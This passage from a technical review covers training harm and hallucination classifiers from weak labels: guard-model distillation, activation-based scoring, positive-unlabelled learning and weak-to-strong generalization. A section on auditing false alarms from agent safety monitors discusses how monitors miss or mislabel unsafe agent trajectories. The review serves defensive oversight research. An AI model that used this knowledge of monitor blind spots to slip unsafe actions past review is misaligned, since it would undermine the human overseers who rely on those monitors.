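| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |

The better mode gained 5 to 10 points on three of these sets, but the worse mode lost 2 to 11 points. The report's average scores use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A developer would need trusted labels under their own policy to choose the right mode.

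In the last step, the team again split the data and used Qwen3-32B as a teacher to correct the labels. This raised average F1 on prompts by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode, and on responses by 0.50 and 0.76. These gains were much smaller than the gain from choosing the right mode. The strict-mode gain on prompts came entirely from ToxicChat, where F1 rose by 3.3 points, since the changes on the other six sets added up to zero.

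### Filling gaps in harmful training data

In an earlier paper, *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) combined generated text with a guard model's labels. The teacher was the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and the student was a 435-million-parameter version of DeBERTa. They reasoned that existing datasets contain too few kinds of harmful prompt, so a student trained on them misses new kinds. They therefore had a language model write 100,000 more harmful prompts. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful response to each prompt, and the teacher labelled the results.

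Across four test sets, the generated data raised the student's average F1 from 0.727 to 0.736. The average area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, rose from 0.796 to 0.836. The area rose from 0.787 to 0.879 on the OpenAI set and from 0.684 to 0.755 on ToxicChat, but fell slightly on WildGuardMix, the source of the original training data. This suggests that the new prompts filled gaps in WildGuardMix. The student also scored higher than its teacher on average, perhaps because it had also learned from WildGuardMix's labels.

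Lee and colleagues tried softening the teacher's labels with several temperatures, but hard labels worked best. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports similar results with hard and soft labels. Together, these findings suggest that soft labels are optional for yes-or-no safety classification.

### A weak teacher and a classifier for ordinary processors

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method for building classifiers that don't need a graphics processor. Llama Guard 3 8B labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets in roughly eight hours, assigning each prompt to one of seven harm categories or marking it safe.

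The researchers tested several guard models and chose this teacher because it had the highest macro F1 over the seven categories, though that was only 0.517. They then tested the teacher and students on 6,361 prompts with labels from existing benchmarks rather than from the teacher. In contrast, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) evaluates its distilled probes against Llama Guard's labels, so a good score measures agreement with Llama Guard, including its mistakes.

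The main results were:

| Model | Macro F1, standard prompts | Macro F1, adversarial prompts | Harmful prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 0.556 | 0.588 | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | 0.503 | 0.568 | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT (student) | 0.500 | 0.618 | 77.1% | 10.3% |

DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and takes about 24 milliseconds per prompt on a desktop processor. A classifier that only counts words and character sequences had the best student score on standard prompts, 0.529, but flagged 25% of the safe ones.

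Da Cruz Filho and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their claim that the small models' real advantage is raising fewer false alarms. Only the Qwen student raised fewer than the 8-billion-parameter teacher, by 23 to 29 out of 600 safe prompts, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap. This student also flagged fewer harmful prompts, so it may have been less likely to flag any prompt, safe or harmful.

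A weak teacher does most damage in rare categories such as self-harm, a label Llama Guard gave to only about 1,300 prompts. Suppose the corpus really contains 1,500 self-harm prompts, and the teacher identifies 60% of them but also labels 0.4% of the other prompts as self-harm. The student then gets 900 correct self-harm labels and about 380 wrong ones. The teacher labels most of the other 600 self-harm prompts "safe", so the student learns to miss prompts like them, as in the earlier self-training example.

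To stop common categories from dominating training, the researchers weighted each category's positive examples by the square root of its ratio of negatives to positives, capped at 12. The weight for self-harm is about 8.6. In a test on a small convolutional network, removing the weights reduced F1 for self-harm from 0.573 to 0.196. Weighting doesn't correct the teacher's mistakes, so in the invented case each of the 380 wrong self-harm labels would also count about 8.6 times.

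Soft targets can preserve information about a rare class, provided the teacher has learned it. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits used to train a student. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they raised its overall tendency to predict 3. Their teacher had trained on many threes, however. If a guard model doesn't recognise veiled references to self-harm, its soft targets won't contain the information a student needs to recognise them.

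The researchers corrected two known blind spots in the teacher's labels. They added the "sensitive information" label to 1,711 prompts containing synthetic personal data. They also rechecked "safe" verdicts on two collections of deliberately harmful prompts and dropped 90 prompts that they couldn't resolve. Neither correction required new human labels, because the source of each prompt already indicated what it contained. The corrections had no clear effect on the scores in the small-network test.

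For harmful advice, every model had an F1 of roughly 0.20 on the full benchmark. The researchers blame the definition of the category, because models of very different sizes failed in the same way. But all the students had learned from Llama Guard's labels, so their failures are not independent evidence. The definition may still be part of the problem, because it is broader than the corresponding category in Llama Guard's policy. Llama Guard had no separate code for the additional harms, so the students had little chance to learn them.

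### Small classifiers against prompted models

A large model that can label the corpus can also classify live traffic directly. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two open models that do this by reasoning about whether a given text violates a written policy supplied with it. The 20-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 82.9% on the OpenAI moderation set and 79.9% on ToxicChat. The much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 79.8% and 81.0%.

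Smaller trained guard models can reach similar scores. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 81.3% and 82.8% on the same two sets in loose mode, although the evaluations may differ in detail. On a test with changing policies, Feng and colleagues report 88.2 for their fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model and 88.8 for a prompted 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) claims, based on the developers' own evaluation, that its 9-billion-parameter model equals or exceeds the accuracy of frontier models in seven areas of harm.

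OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform its prompted gpt-oss-safeguard models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models when developers have too few samples to train a good classifier for each risk, or when a policy must change quickly. *CHAIRO* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which fine-tuned models often fail on rules absent from their training, while prompted models are sensitive to small changes in wording when the rules are ambiguous.

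### How to spend a few hundred trusted labels

A developer with a few hundred trusted labels can use them to train a classifier directly, to check a teacher or to improve its policy prompt. The table below compares the classifiers that Dinută and colleagues trained only on labels from WildGuardMix with Llama Guard 3 8B, as tested by the Qwen Team. All scores are F1 out of 100:

| Test set | Trained on 200 labels | Trained on 2,000 labels | Llama Guard 3 8B |
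|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard prompts | 74.8 | 82.8 | 76.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 64.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| OpenAI set | 53.1 | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard responses | 58.6 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 responses | 56.6 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| XSTest responses | 56.0 | 64.1 | 89.8 |

The two papers may have prepared the test sets differently, so small gaps between their scores are uninformative. But a classifier trained directly on 200 labels scored lower than an existing guard model on all six sets. With 2,000 labels, it scored clearly higher on WildGuard prompts, where the training and test data came from the same source, but still far lower on the OpenAI set and XSTest. So a team with a few hundred labels should usually start with labels from a larger model.

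Developers should check the teacher before using it to label the whole corpus, because a poor teacher makes every later step worse. Suppose 150 of 300 trusted labels are harmful and the teacher finds 74% of them. The 95% margin of error on that recall is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to identify a very poor teacher. If the 150 are divided equally among seven categories, the margin for each category is about 19 points, so a serious weakness in a rare harm could go unnoticed. It would be better to include more examples of the most important harms in the trusted set.

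The trusted labels are worth using to revise the policy prompt when the teacher's errors show a pattern. If the teacher flags every mild insult and the policy permits them, adding one sentence to the prompt could correct thousands of labels. OpenAI notes that safety classifiers depend on clear definitions of harmful content. The developer should set aside some trusted labels to test the new prompt, since a prompt adjusted to fit 300 examples may not work on others.

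*GSPR* (2025) gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the correct labels, asked it to explain them, and kept 1,383 explanations that had the right format and ended in the correct labels. This removes obvious failures, but a model that already has the answer can reach it with poor reasoning, so a matching label doesn't show that the explanation is sound.

Direct training makes more sense when the teacher lacks the necessary knowledge and a better prompt doesn't help, as might happen with specialist chemistry or one company's rules for agents. *LionGuard 2* (2025) says that fine-tuning a small guard model often takes more than a million labelled examples, and recommends training a classifier on pre-trained embeddings instead.

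The choice of examples matters in all of these cases. The blog post *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises a Google Research experiment that replaced about 100,000 crowd-sourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels on texts near the decision boundary. Agreement with experts was 55% to 65% higher on a model with 3.25 billion parameters. The experiment changed both the labellers and the texts, so it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing texts near the boundary.

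## Learning from unlabelled mixtures and labels of one class

A larger model can supply labels because it learned about harm in pre-training. Unlabelled outputs also hold some information of their own, because safe and harmful outputs follow different distributions. If π is the prevalence of harm, unlabelled outputs follow the mixture

P_unlabelled = (1 − π) P_safe + π P_harmful

The distribution each output came from is unknown, and π usually is too. A classifier can still learn to separate harmful outputs from harmless ones if the harmful outputs differ clearly from the harmless ones in a model's activations, if labelled examples of one class are available, or if there is a second mixture with a different prevalence.

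### Separating a mixture by its activations

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, separate truthful answers from hallucinated ones, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Truthful is the positive class in their work. They assume that most answers are truthful and have activations near the average, while hallucinated answers lie further out in a few directions. The method has five steps:

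1. Record the activations fᵢ at the last token of each unlabelled answer, at one layer of the model, and subtract their average μ.
2. Find the direction v₁ along which these centred activations vary most. This is the leading singular vector of the matrix of activations. The next ones, v₂, v₃ and so on, capture as much as possible of the remaining variation.
3. Score each answer by how far it lies from the average along the first k directions, with the singular values σⱼ as weights: ζᵢ = (1/k) Σ σⱼ ⟨fᵢ − μ, vⱼ⟩².
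4. Label answers that score above a threshold T as hallucinated and the rest as truthful.
5. Train a small neural network on the activations with these noisy labels, and use it to classify new answers.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often elicit misconceptions, the method had an AUC of 0.786 with Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on the true label of every answer. Du and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, k and T, although they write that their method needs no manual annotation. Setting aside these answers and a quarter of the questions for testing left about 510 unlabelled answers. The choice of layer also matters a great deal, as AUC fell to 0.658 when they added up the scores from all layers instead of using the best one.

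*VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) uses the same score to find malicious prompts to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Here malicious is the positive class. In the main experiment, 0.5% of the unlabelled prompts were malicious. VLMGuard's average AUC over three test sets was 0.930 with LLaVA and 0.948 with Qwen2.5-VL 7B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, prompted to judge the same prompts, had an average of 0.894. The comparison somewhat favours VLMGuard, because its unlabelled prompts came from the same datasets as the test prompts. VLMGuard also needs 100 labelled prompts to choose the layer, k and T.

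Low prevalence makes the leading directions less reliable. If the average activations of the two classes are a distance Δ apart, then at prevalence π the difference between the classes adds π(1 − π)Δ² to the variance along the line joining the averages. Suppose Δ is 10, and the prompts in each class have a variance of 1 along this line and 4 along another direction that reflects length. At a prevalence of 10%, the class difference adds 9, for a total variance of 10, so the leading direction separates harmful prompts from safe ones. At 0.5%, it adds only about 0.5, for a total of 1.5, so the leading direction reflects length, and the score would pick out unusually long and unusually short prompts.

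Fang and colleagues saw a related fault when they back-translated benign prompts. The new wording raised the scores so much that they overlapped heavily with those of malicious prompts. The classifier from the last step separated the two groups better, probably because it uses the full activations rather than a few directions. Training a classifier on the noisy labels therefore works better than using the score itself to classify prompts.

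In their most extreme test, the unlabelled data contained only one malicious prompt, and AUC was still 0.882. One prompt can hardly determine the leading directions, so much of this performance may have come from the labelled validation prompts. The researchers used those to choose the layer and k that best separated malicious prompts from benign ones.

### Shifting the activations with a few labelled exemplars

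HaloScope's results vary between language models. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, measured its AUC on TruthfulQA as 0.813 with Qwen2.5 7B but 0.706 with Llama 3.1 8B, slightly below the 0.714 of perplexity, a simple measure of how low a probability a model assigns to its own answer. They argue that truthful and hallucinated answers often overlap in a model's activations because pre-training shapes those activations for predicting the next word.

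Their own method moves the activations apart with a Truthfulness Separator Vector, a list of about 4,000 trainable numbers. The language model's weights stay fixed. The steps are:

1. Label a few exemplars, 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other datasets.
2. Add the vector v to the activations h at one intermediate layer, so that h becomes h + λv at every token. The strength λ is 5. This shift also changes the activations in all later layers.
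3. Take the final layer's activations at the last token and scale them to length 1, giving r. Each class has a prototype μ, a running average of the directions of its examples. The probability of class c is p(c | r) = exp(κ μ_c · r) / Σ exp(κ μ_c′ · r), where the sum covers both classes and κ is 10. Adjust v to reduce the cross-entropy on the exemplars.
4. Assign soft pseudo-labels to the unlabelled answers, with class totals that match the class shares among the exemplars.
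5. Add the 128 most confident pseudo-labelled answers to the exemplars and train v again.

If κ is 10 and an answer's r has a dot product of 0.8 with the truthful prototype and 0.6 with the hallucinated one, the difference times κ is 2, which gives the answer an 88% probability of being truthful.

The fourth step uses optimal transport, a method for matching one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty. It chooses pseudo-label probabilities q that are close to the model's probabilities p and add up to a fixed total for each class. An algorithm raises p to the 20th power, then alternates between rescaling the results so that each answer's probabilities add up to 1 and rescaling them so that each class's probabilities add up to its total.

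Suppose four answers have hallucination probabilities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, and half of the exemplars are hallucinated. A threshold of 0.5 would label all four answers hallucinated, but optimal transport labels the first two hallucinated and the other two truthful. The last step measures confidence by the cross-entropy between q and p. This is 0.11 for the answer at 0.90. It is 0.80 for the answer at 0.55, because the model gave the other label a higher probability. The selection therefore favours the answer at 0.90.

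With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was:

| Training data | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars only | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| Exemplars and pseudo-labels | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| True labels for all answers | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

The pseudo-labels closed between half and nearly three-quarters of the gap to full labelling, but the learned shift mattered far more. When Park and colleagues fitted only the prototypes, without the shift, AUC was between 0.51 and 0.54, and pseudo-labels barely helped. This fits the cluster assumption, since unlabelled answers are of little use until the two classes form separate groups.

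The researchers also varied the number of exemplars from 8 to 64. With 32 or 64, AUC came close to that of full labelling, but 8 were too few to work well. These counts exclude another 100 labelled answers used to choose the layer and other settings, so the TruthfulQA result depends on 132 labels. A developer would probably need such labels again for a new task, because the best layer differed between datasets.

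About 95% of the selected pseudo-labels were correct on TruthfulQA and 89% on TriviaQA. When the researchers flipped labels until 25% of the TruthfulQA pseudo-labels were wrong, AUC fell to 0.813, hardly better than with exemplars alone.

Optimal transport also needs realistic class shares. Reversing the class shares in the exemplars lowered AUC from 0.842 to 0.821 on TruthfulQA and from 0.858 to 0.827 on SciQ. Harmful outputs are much rarer than hallucinations are in these datasets, so the problem would be worse for a safety classifier. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 32 outputs has a 72% chance of containing no harmful ones. A balanced set of exemplars would avoid this, but optimal transport would then assign half the unlabelled outputs to the harmful class, so a developer would have to set the class totals from a separate estimate of prevalence. These experiments tested only hallucination,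 so it is also unclear whether one learned shift could separate many kinds of harm.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

Sometimes a developer has labels for only one class. For example, user reports can supply confirmed harmful outputs, while the unreported outputs are a mixture of safe and harmful ones. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on both sets. Treating every unreported output as safe would mislabel the harmful ones and teach the classifier to accept outputs like them.

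Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published a correction for this in 2008. It starts with a model g(x) that predicts whether an output has a label, not whether it is harmful. Let c be the share of harmful outputs that have labels. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of all harmful ones, then

g(x) = c × p(harmful | x), and therefore p(harmful | x) = g(x) / c

If the model gives an output a score of 0.12 and 20% of harmful outputs have labels, the corrected probability of harm is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. Among 1,000 outputs with this score, about 120 have labels. Since only one in five harmful outputs gets a label, about 600 are harmful.

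A developer rarely knows c but can estimate it by averaging g over labelled harmful outputs that were not used in training. This works if these outputs are unmistakably harmful, because p(harmful | x) is then 1 and g(x) equals c. Dividing every score by the constant c doesn't change the ranking of outputs, so the correction affects thresholds and calibration but not AUC.

The assumption that labelled positives are a random sample often fails. Suppose half of all harmful outputs are blatant and half are veiled, and users report 35% of the blatant ones and 5% of the veiled ones. c is still 20%. A veiled output that is certainly harmful scores 0.05, which gives a corrected probability of only 0.25. A blatant one that is certainly harmful scores 0.35, which gives an impossible probability of 1.75. The ranking is also wrong, because an output in the blatant style with only a 20% chance of being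 harmful scores 0.07, higher than the veiled output.

Another approach trains the harm classifier directly by estimating its average loss on safe outputs. Let R⁺ be the average loss when the target is harmful and R⁻ the average loss when the target is safe. The unlabelled data contain a share π of harmful outputs, so subtracting their part of the loss leaves the part that comes from safe outputs:

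R = π R⁺_positive + (R⁻_unlabelled − π R⁻_positive)

The term in brackets estimates a loss that can't be negative, but the estimate can fall below zero when a network memorises the labelled examples. Suppose 10% of unlabelled outputs are harmful, and the network scores these at 0.95, the safe outputs near 0 and the labelled harmful outputs at 0.999. R⁻_unlabelled is then 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30, and π R⁻_positive is 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.69, so the term is −0.39. Ordinary training would push the term even lower by making the network memorise the labelled outputs more firmly.

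The non-negative risk estimator, which Kiryo, Niu and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the term in brackets with zero whenever it is negative. This removes the reward for memorising. The estimator still requires an estimate of π and assumes that the labelled positives are representative of the harmful outputs in the unlabelled data.

### Two mixtures with different prevalence

A developer can even do without labels for individual outputs if two unlabelled sets differ in prevalence and both prevalences are known. Suppose set A is 70% harmful and set B is 20% harmful. A classifier flags 59% of A and 24% of B. If its recall is r and its false-positive rate is s, then

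0.7r + 0.3s = 0.59
0.2r + 0.8s = 0.24

The only solution is a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The same reasoning gives the classifier's average loss, and a developer can train it to reduce that loss. With prevalences θ_A and θ_B in the two sets and π in the data of interest, the loss is

R = [π((1 − θ_B) R⁺_A − (1 − θ_A) R⁺_B) + (1 − π)(θ_A R⁻_B − θ_B R⁻_A)] / (θ_A − θ_B)

Positive-unlabelled learning is the special case in which A contains only labelled positives, so θ_A is 1, and B is the ordinary unlabelled mixture, so θ_B is π. The two sets must differ in their share of positives because the formula divides by θ_A − θ_B. A difference of 0.05 magnifies random errors in the measured losses ten times as much as a difference of 0.5. With no difference, the two sets provide no information about which outputs are harmful.

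*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) forms the two sets from a language model's labels, with the examples labelled positive in one set and the rest in the other. It uses 50 trusted labels to estimate the share of true positives in each set, then trains a classifier with the loss above. The classifier relabels the whole corpus, which gives two cleaner sets for the next round. To keep the classifier from memorising its training data, the method splits the loss into one part per class and multiplies any part that becomes negative by −0.001, which turns it into a small positive penalty.

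One of their six tasks was to classify responses as safe or dangerous, using a dataset from Safe RLHF, a project on training safer language models. Five small open models provided the first labels, and the classifier was the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Accuracy rose steadily over five rounds. Final accuracy was about the same whether the proportion of each class was estimated from 50 labels or known exactly. Ordinary training on the language models' labels did poorly on this task. So did a method that accepts only high-confidence labels, which suggests that many of the wrong labels had high confidence.

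The theory behind this loss assumes that harmful outputs come from the same distribution in both sets, and that safe outputs do too. Splitting the data by a language model's verdicts violates this assumption, because the harmful outputs it recognises go into one set and the veiled ones it misses go into the other. The steady gains suggest that the method tolerates some violation, but they don't show whether the classifier learned to detect the harms that the language model consistently missed.

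The method also helps less when the initial labels are too inaccurate. Asano and colleagues found little improvement on a fake-news task where the initial labels were only about 60% accurate. Another weakness is that the 50 trusted labels give only rough estimates of the class shares. If 25 of them fall in each set, the 95% margin of error on a share of 70% is about 18 percentage points.

### Finding false alarms from agent monitors

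The central problem in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the selection of the labelled examples. The researchers studied safety monitors, which are classifiers that raise an alarm when an agent's trajectory looks unsafe. Across four combinations of monitor and dataset, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. They wanted human reviewers to see the likely false alarms first.

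**Safe is the positive class in this study.** In each combination, the labelled positives are 40 trajectories that people had verified as safe and that had not triggered an alarm. The unlabelled data are the trajectories that did trigger an alarm, a mixture of unsafe ones and safe ones that the monitor wrongly flagged.

The monitor accepted every labelled trajectory, so the labelled trajectories are not a random sample of safe ones. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever an agent deletes files. A trajectory in which an agent deletes temporary files with permission is safe, but it can't appear among the labelled examples. Its chance of being labelled is 0 rather than c, so the Elkan-Noto correction can't recover its probability of being safe. A classifier that learns to recognise the accepted trajectories may repeat the monitor's decisions.

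Yan and colleagues address this in several stages. They first train a classifier to distinguish accepted trajectories from alarms, then move the activations of each verified-safe trajectory towards the classifier's boundary, so that it looks more like a borderline alarm. Training normally pushes the safety scores of all alarms below those of the safe trajectories, but their method reduces this pressure on alarms that are plausibly false. Three models trained from different starting points then rank the alarms, and a student model learns from their median ranking. The last stage adjusts the student model's ranking according to how the alarms relate to one another and to the verified-safe trajectories.

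The main test had 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. The macro AUPRC below is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding false alarms, averaged over the four combinations. The counts are averages over three training runs:

| Ranking method | Macro AUPRC | False alarms among first 27 | False alarms among first 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own score | 0.5339 | 12.0 | 50.0 |
| Non-negative risk estimator | 0.5341 | 12.7 | 52.3 |
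| Prompted Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5778 | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA | 0.5917 | 17.0 | 53.3 |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.6444 | 22.7 | 65.0 |

PULDA, the best of the eight earlier positive-unlabelled methods in the comparison, also matches its predicted class shares to an estimate of prevalence. The non-negative risk estimator was no better than the monitor's own score. Reviewing 27 alarms in random order would also find about 12.7 false ones. One would expect this result if the labelled trajectories contain little information about the safe ones that trigger alarms.

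When 5% of the alarms, or 27, were reviewed, the new method found 33.3% more false alarms than PULDA. That gain is only 5.7 alarms, spread over four combinations with about seven reviewed alarms in each. The three training runs ranked the same set of alarms, so comparing them shows how much the result depends on training but not how it would change with different alarms.

A larger test used 4,054 alarms that two monitors raised on Agent-SafetyBench, another set of agent tasks. AUPRC rose from 0.244 with PULDA to 0.287 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.031 to 0.056), which is much stronger evidence that the ranking improved. The first 5% of alarms, about 203, included 94 false ones, compared with 66 for PULDA. More than half of those 203 were still genuine, so dismissing them automatically would have hidden real unsafe behaviour. The researchers leave every alarm in force until a person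 has reviewed it.

Correcting for the monitor's selection explains only part of the improvement. The basic version had an AUPRC of 0.584. Moving the safe trajectories and protecting plausible false alarms added 0.019, learning from the three models' rankings added 0.016, and the final adjustment added 0.025. AUPRC also rose with the number of verified-safe trajectories, from 0.593 with 10 to 0.665 with 80, but all of these were trajectories the monitor had accepted. As reviewers work through the queue, they confirm some alarms as false, and a developer could use these as labelled examples of the safe behaviour the original set lacked.

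## When a student can outperform its teacher

Some students are more accurate than their teachers, as the HarmAug student was on average. To be more accurate, a student must disagree with some of its teacher's labels, because reproducing them all would also reproduce the mistakes. A student can correct a wrong label if fitting that label would make it misclassify similar texts that the teacher labelled correctly. Whether this happens depends on which texts the teacher mislabels and how many.

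### Scattered and clustered mistakes

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 harmful outputs and mislabels 200 of them as safe. The outputs form 100 groups of ten near-paraphrases. Consistency training forces the student to give every output in a group the same label, which is the one the teacher gave most often in that group.

| Where the 200 mistakes fall | Labels in each affected group | Student's mistakes |
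|---|---|---|
| Two in every group | 8 harmful, 2 safe | 0 |
| Eight in each of 25 groups | 2 harmful, 8 safe | 250 |
| All ten in each of 20 groups, which share a language | 10 safe | 200 |

When the mistakes are spread evenly, the correct labels outvote them in every group. If the mistakes were random, a few groups would have five or more wrong labels, and the student would make about 20 mistakes. When the mistakes cover one language or one style of request, there are no correct labels nearby to outvote them. In the middle row, consistency does harm because the student also mislabels the 50 examples in the affected groups that the teacher labeled correctly.

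In this example, the student's agreement with its teacher is misleading. When the teacher's mistakes are spread evenly, the student disagrees with 200 of the teacher's labels and is right each time. If the teacher instead mislabels a whole language, the student agrees with every label and misses 200 harmful outputs. A developer who tested both students against the teacher's labels would choose the second, which is the worse classifier.

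### The expansion condition

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, worked out when correct labels can outvote wrong ones. They treat two texts as neighbours if augmentation can turn both into the same text, or nearly the same. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set of texts V contains all the neighbours of its members. A class i satisfies the expansion condition if

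P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c P_i(V), 1}, for every set V with P_i(V) ≤ a

Here P_i(V) is the share of the class that lies in V, and c is the expansion factor. If c is 4, any set with 5% of the harmful outputs has a neighbourhood with at least 20% of them, so no small set is cut off from the rest of the class.

The theory also needs the classes to be separate. Let μ be the share of texts that some augmentation can turn into a text of the other class, as when a paraphrase removes an insult. If the teacher mislabels less than a third of each class and c is above 3, the student that best combines agreement with the pseudo-labels and consistency satisfies

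student's error ≤ (2 / (c − 1)) × teacher's error + (2c / (c − 1)) × μ

In this formula, c can't exceed 1 divided by the teacher's highest error rate in any class. If a teacher mislabels 20% of each class, c is at most 5, so the lowest error the formula can guarantee for the student is 10% plus 2.5μ. If μ is 4%, meaning that 4% of texts have an augmentation that changes their true label, the guaranteed error is 20%, no better than the teacher's.

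Strictly, even the evenly spread mistakes fail the condition, because a complete group of ten has no neighbours outside itself. Wei and colleagues note that they can relax the condition to cover only sets of mislabelled examples. The two mislabelled outputs in each group then have a neighbourhood of ten outputs, so c is 5. The mislabelled language still fails, because its 200 outputs have no neighbours outside the language.

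Real students are also inconsistent. For any student, the paper's bound is

student's error ≤ ((c + 1) / (c − 1)) × D + (2c / (c − 1)) × R − teacher's error

where D is the share of texts on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and R is the share on which some augmentation changes the student's verdict. With c at 5, D at 20% and R at 10%, the bound is 35%, well above the teacher's 20%. Four of the six guard models that Pinneri and Louizos trained on paraphrases had average flip rates above 10%. The theory therefore explains how a student can improve on its teacher, but doesn't guarantee that a typical guard model will.

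### Correcting labels and filling gaps

Wei and colleagues illustrated expansion with computer-generated images. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured it on text and analysed two effects. In pseudo-label correction, the student makes fewer mistakes than the teacher on texts the teacher labelled. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on texts the teacher left unlabelled, such as those where its confidence fell below a threshold.

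For correction, their expansion factor c compares correctly labelled texts with mislabelled ones. A set with a share s of the correctly labelled texts in a class must have neighbours among at least a share cs of the mislabelled ones. If the student gives all neighbours the same verdict and doesn't disagree with the teacher too often, then

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate on the class. With evenly spread mistakes, D and α are both 0.2 and c is about 1, so the bound is 10%, although the student actually makes no mistakes. With a mislabelled language, D and c are both 0, and the bound of 20% equals the student's true error.

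Coverage expansion works the same way. If the teacher left three outputs in every group unlabelled, a consistent student would give those outputs their group's label. If it left 30 whole groups unlabelled, no training label would determine how the student classified them.

Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews with a very crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on embeddings from a pre-trained language model. The student's error is the worst of five runs:

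| True class | Measured c | Teacher's error | Student's error, labelled reviews | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

As expected from the bounds, the student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. It also did far better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word. With the two classes weighted equally, average error on the labelled reviews fell from 22% to about 20%, which hides the lack of progress on positive reviews. If a safety teacher missed a third of harmful outputs, its student could likewise improve overall while still missing a third.

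The student could correct its teacher's errors because it had knowledge of its own. A classifier that only counted words could have put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduced the rule exactly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) describes how a student can learn more than such a rule from "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern the teacher recognises and one it doesn't. For example, a response containing both an open and a veiled threat could teach the student to recognise veiled threats, even if the teacher detected only the open one.

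### Strong students with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a large model could learn from a much smaller one. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves, with the small model standing in for the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels. Another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels, provided the ceiling. The share of the performance gap that the student recovered is

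PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 50%. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Results were particularly poor for reward models, which predict people's preferences between two chatbot responses. This is a bad sign for safety classifiers, because judging harm also depends on people's standards.

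The best remedy differed by task. For chess puzzles, it was a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next. For reward models, it was further training on the text without labels. For language tasks, it was a confidence loss, which mixes the teacher's label y_T with the student's own prediction rounded to a hard label ŷ:

L = (1 − β) ℓ(y_T, f) + β ℓ(ŷ, f)

The ŷ term is pseudo-labelling of the kind Lee used, with the student as its own teacher. Suppose the teacher labels an output safe, the student scores it at 0.9 for harm, and β is 0.75. The combined target is 0.75, so the student still classifies the output as harmful. This loss raised the share of the gap that GPT-4 recovered to nearly 80%. It also preserves the student's confident mistakes, a problem known in self-training as confirmation bias.

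EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment and tried several changes to the training. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

Later papers give similar reasons why a student does or doesn't outperform its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to complementary knowledge, meaning the student already has some knowledge the teacher lacks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a student can imitate a teacher's mistakes if they are easy to learn. If the teacher mislabels text in one language, that mistake is easy to learn because a single feature identifies the language.

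Training for too long also lets the student learn mistakes in the teacher's labels that it did not copy at first. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which includes tests on preferences about harmlessness, recommends an accurate, well-calibrated teacher and warns against excessive training. A developer needs some trusted labels to know when to stop, because the student's fit to the teacher's labels keeps improving even as it learns the mistakes in them.

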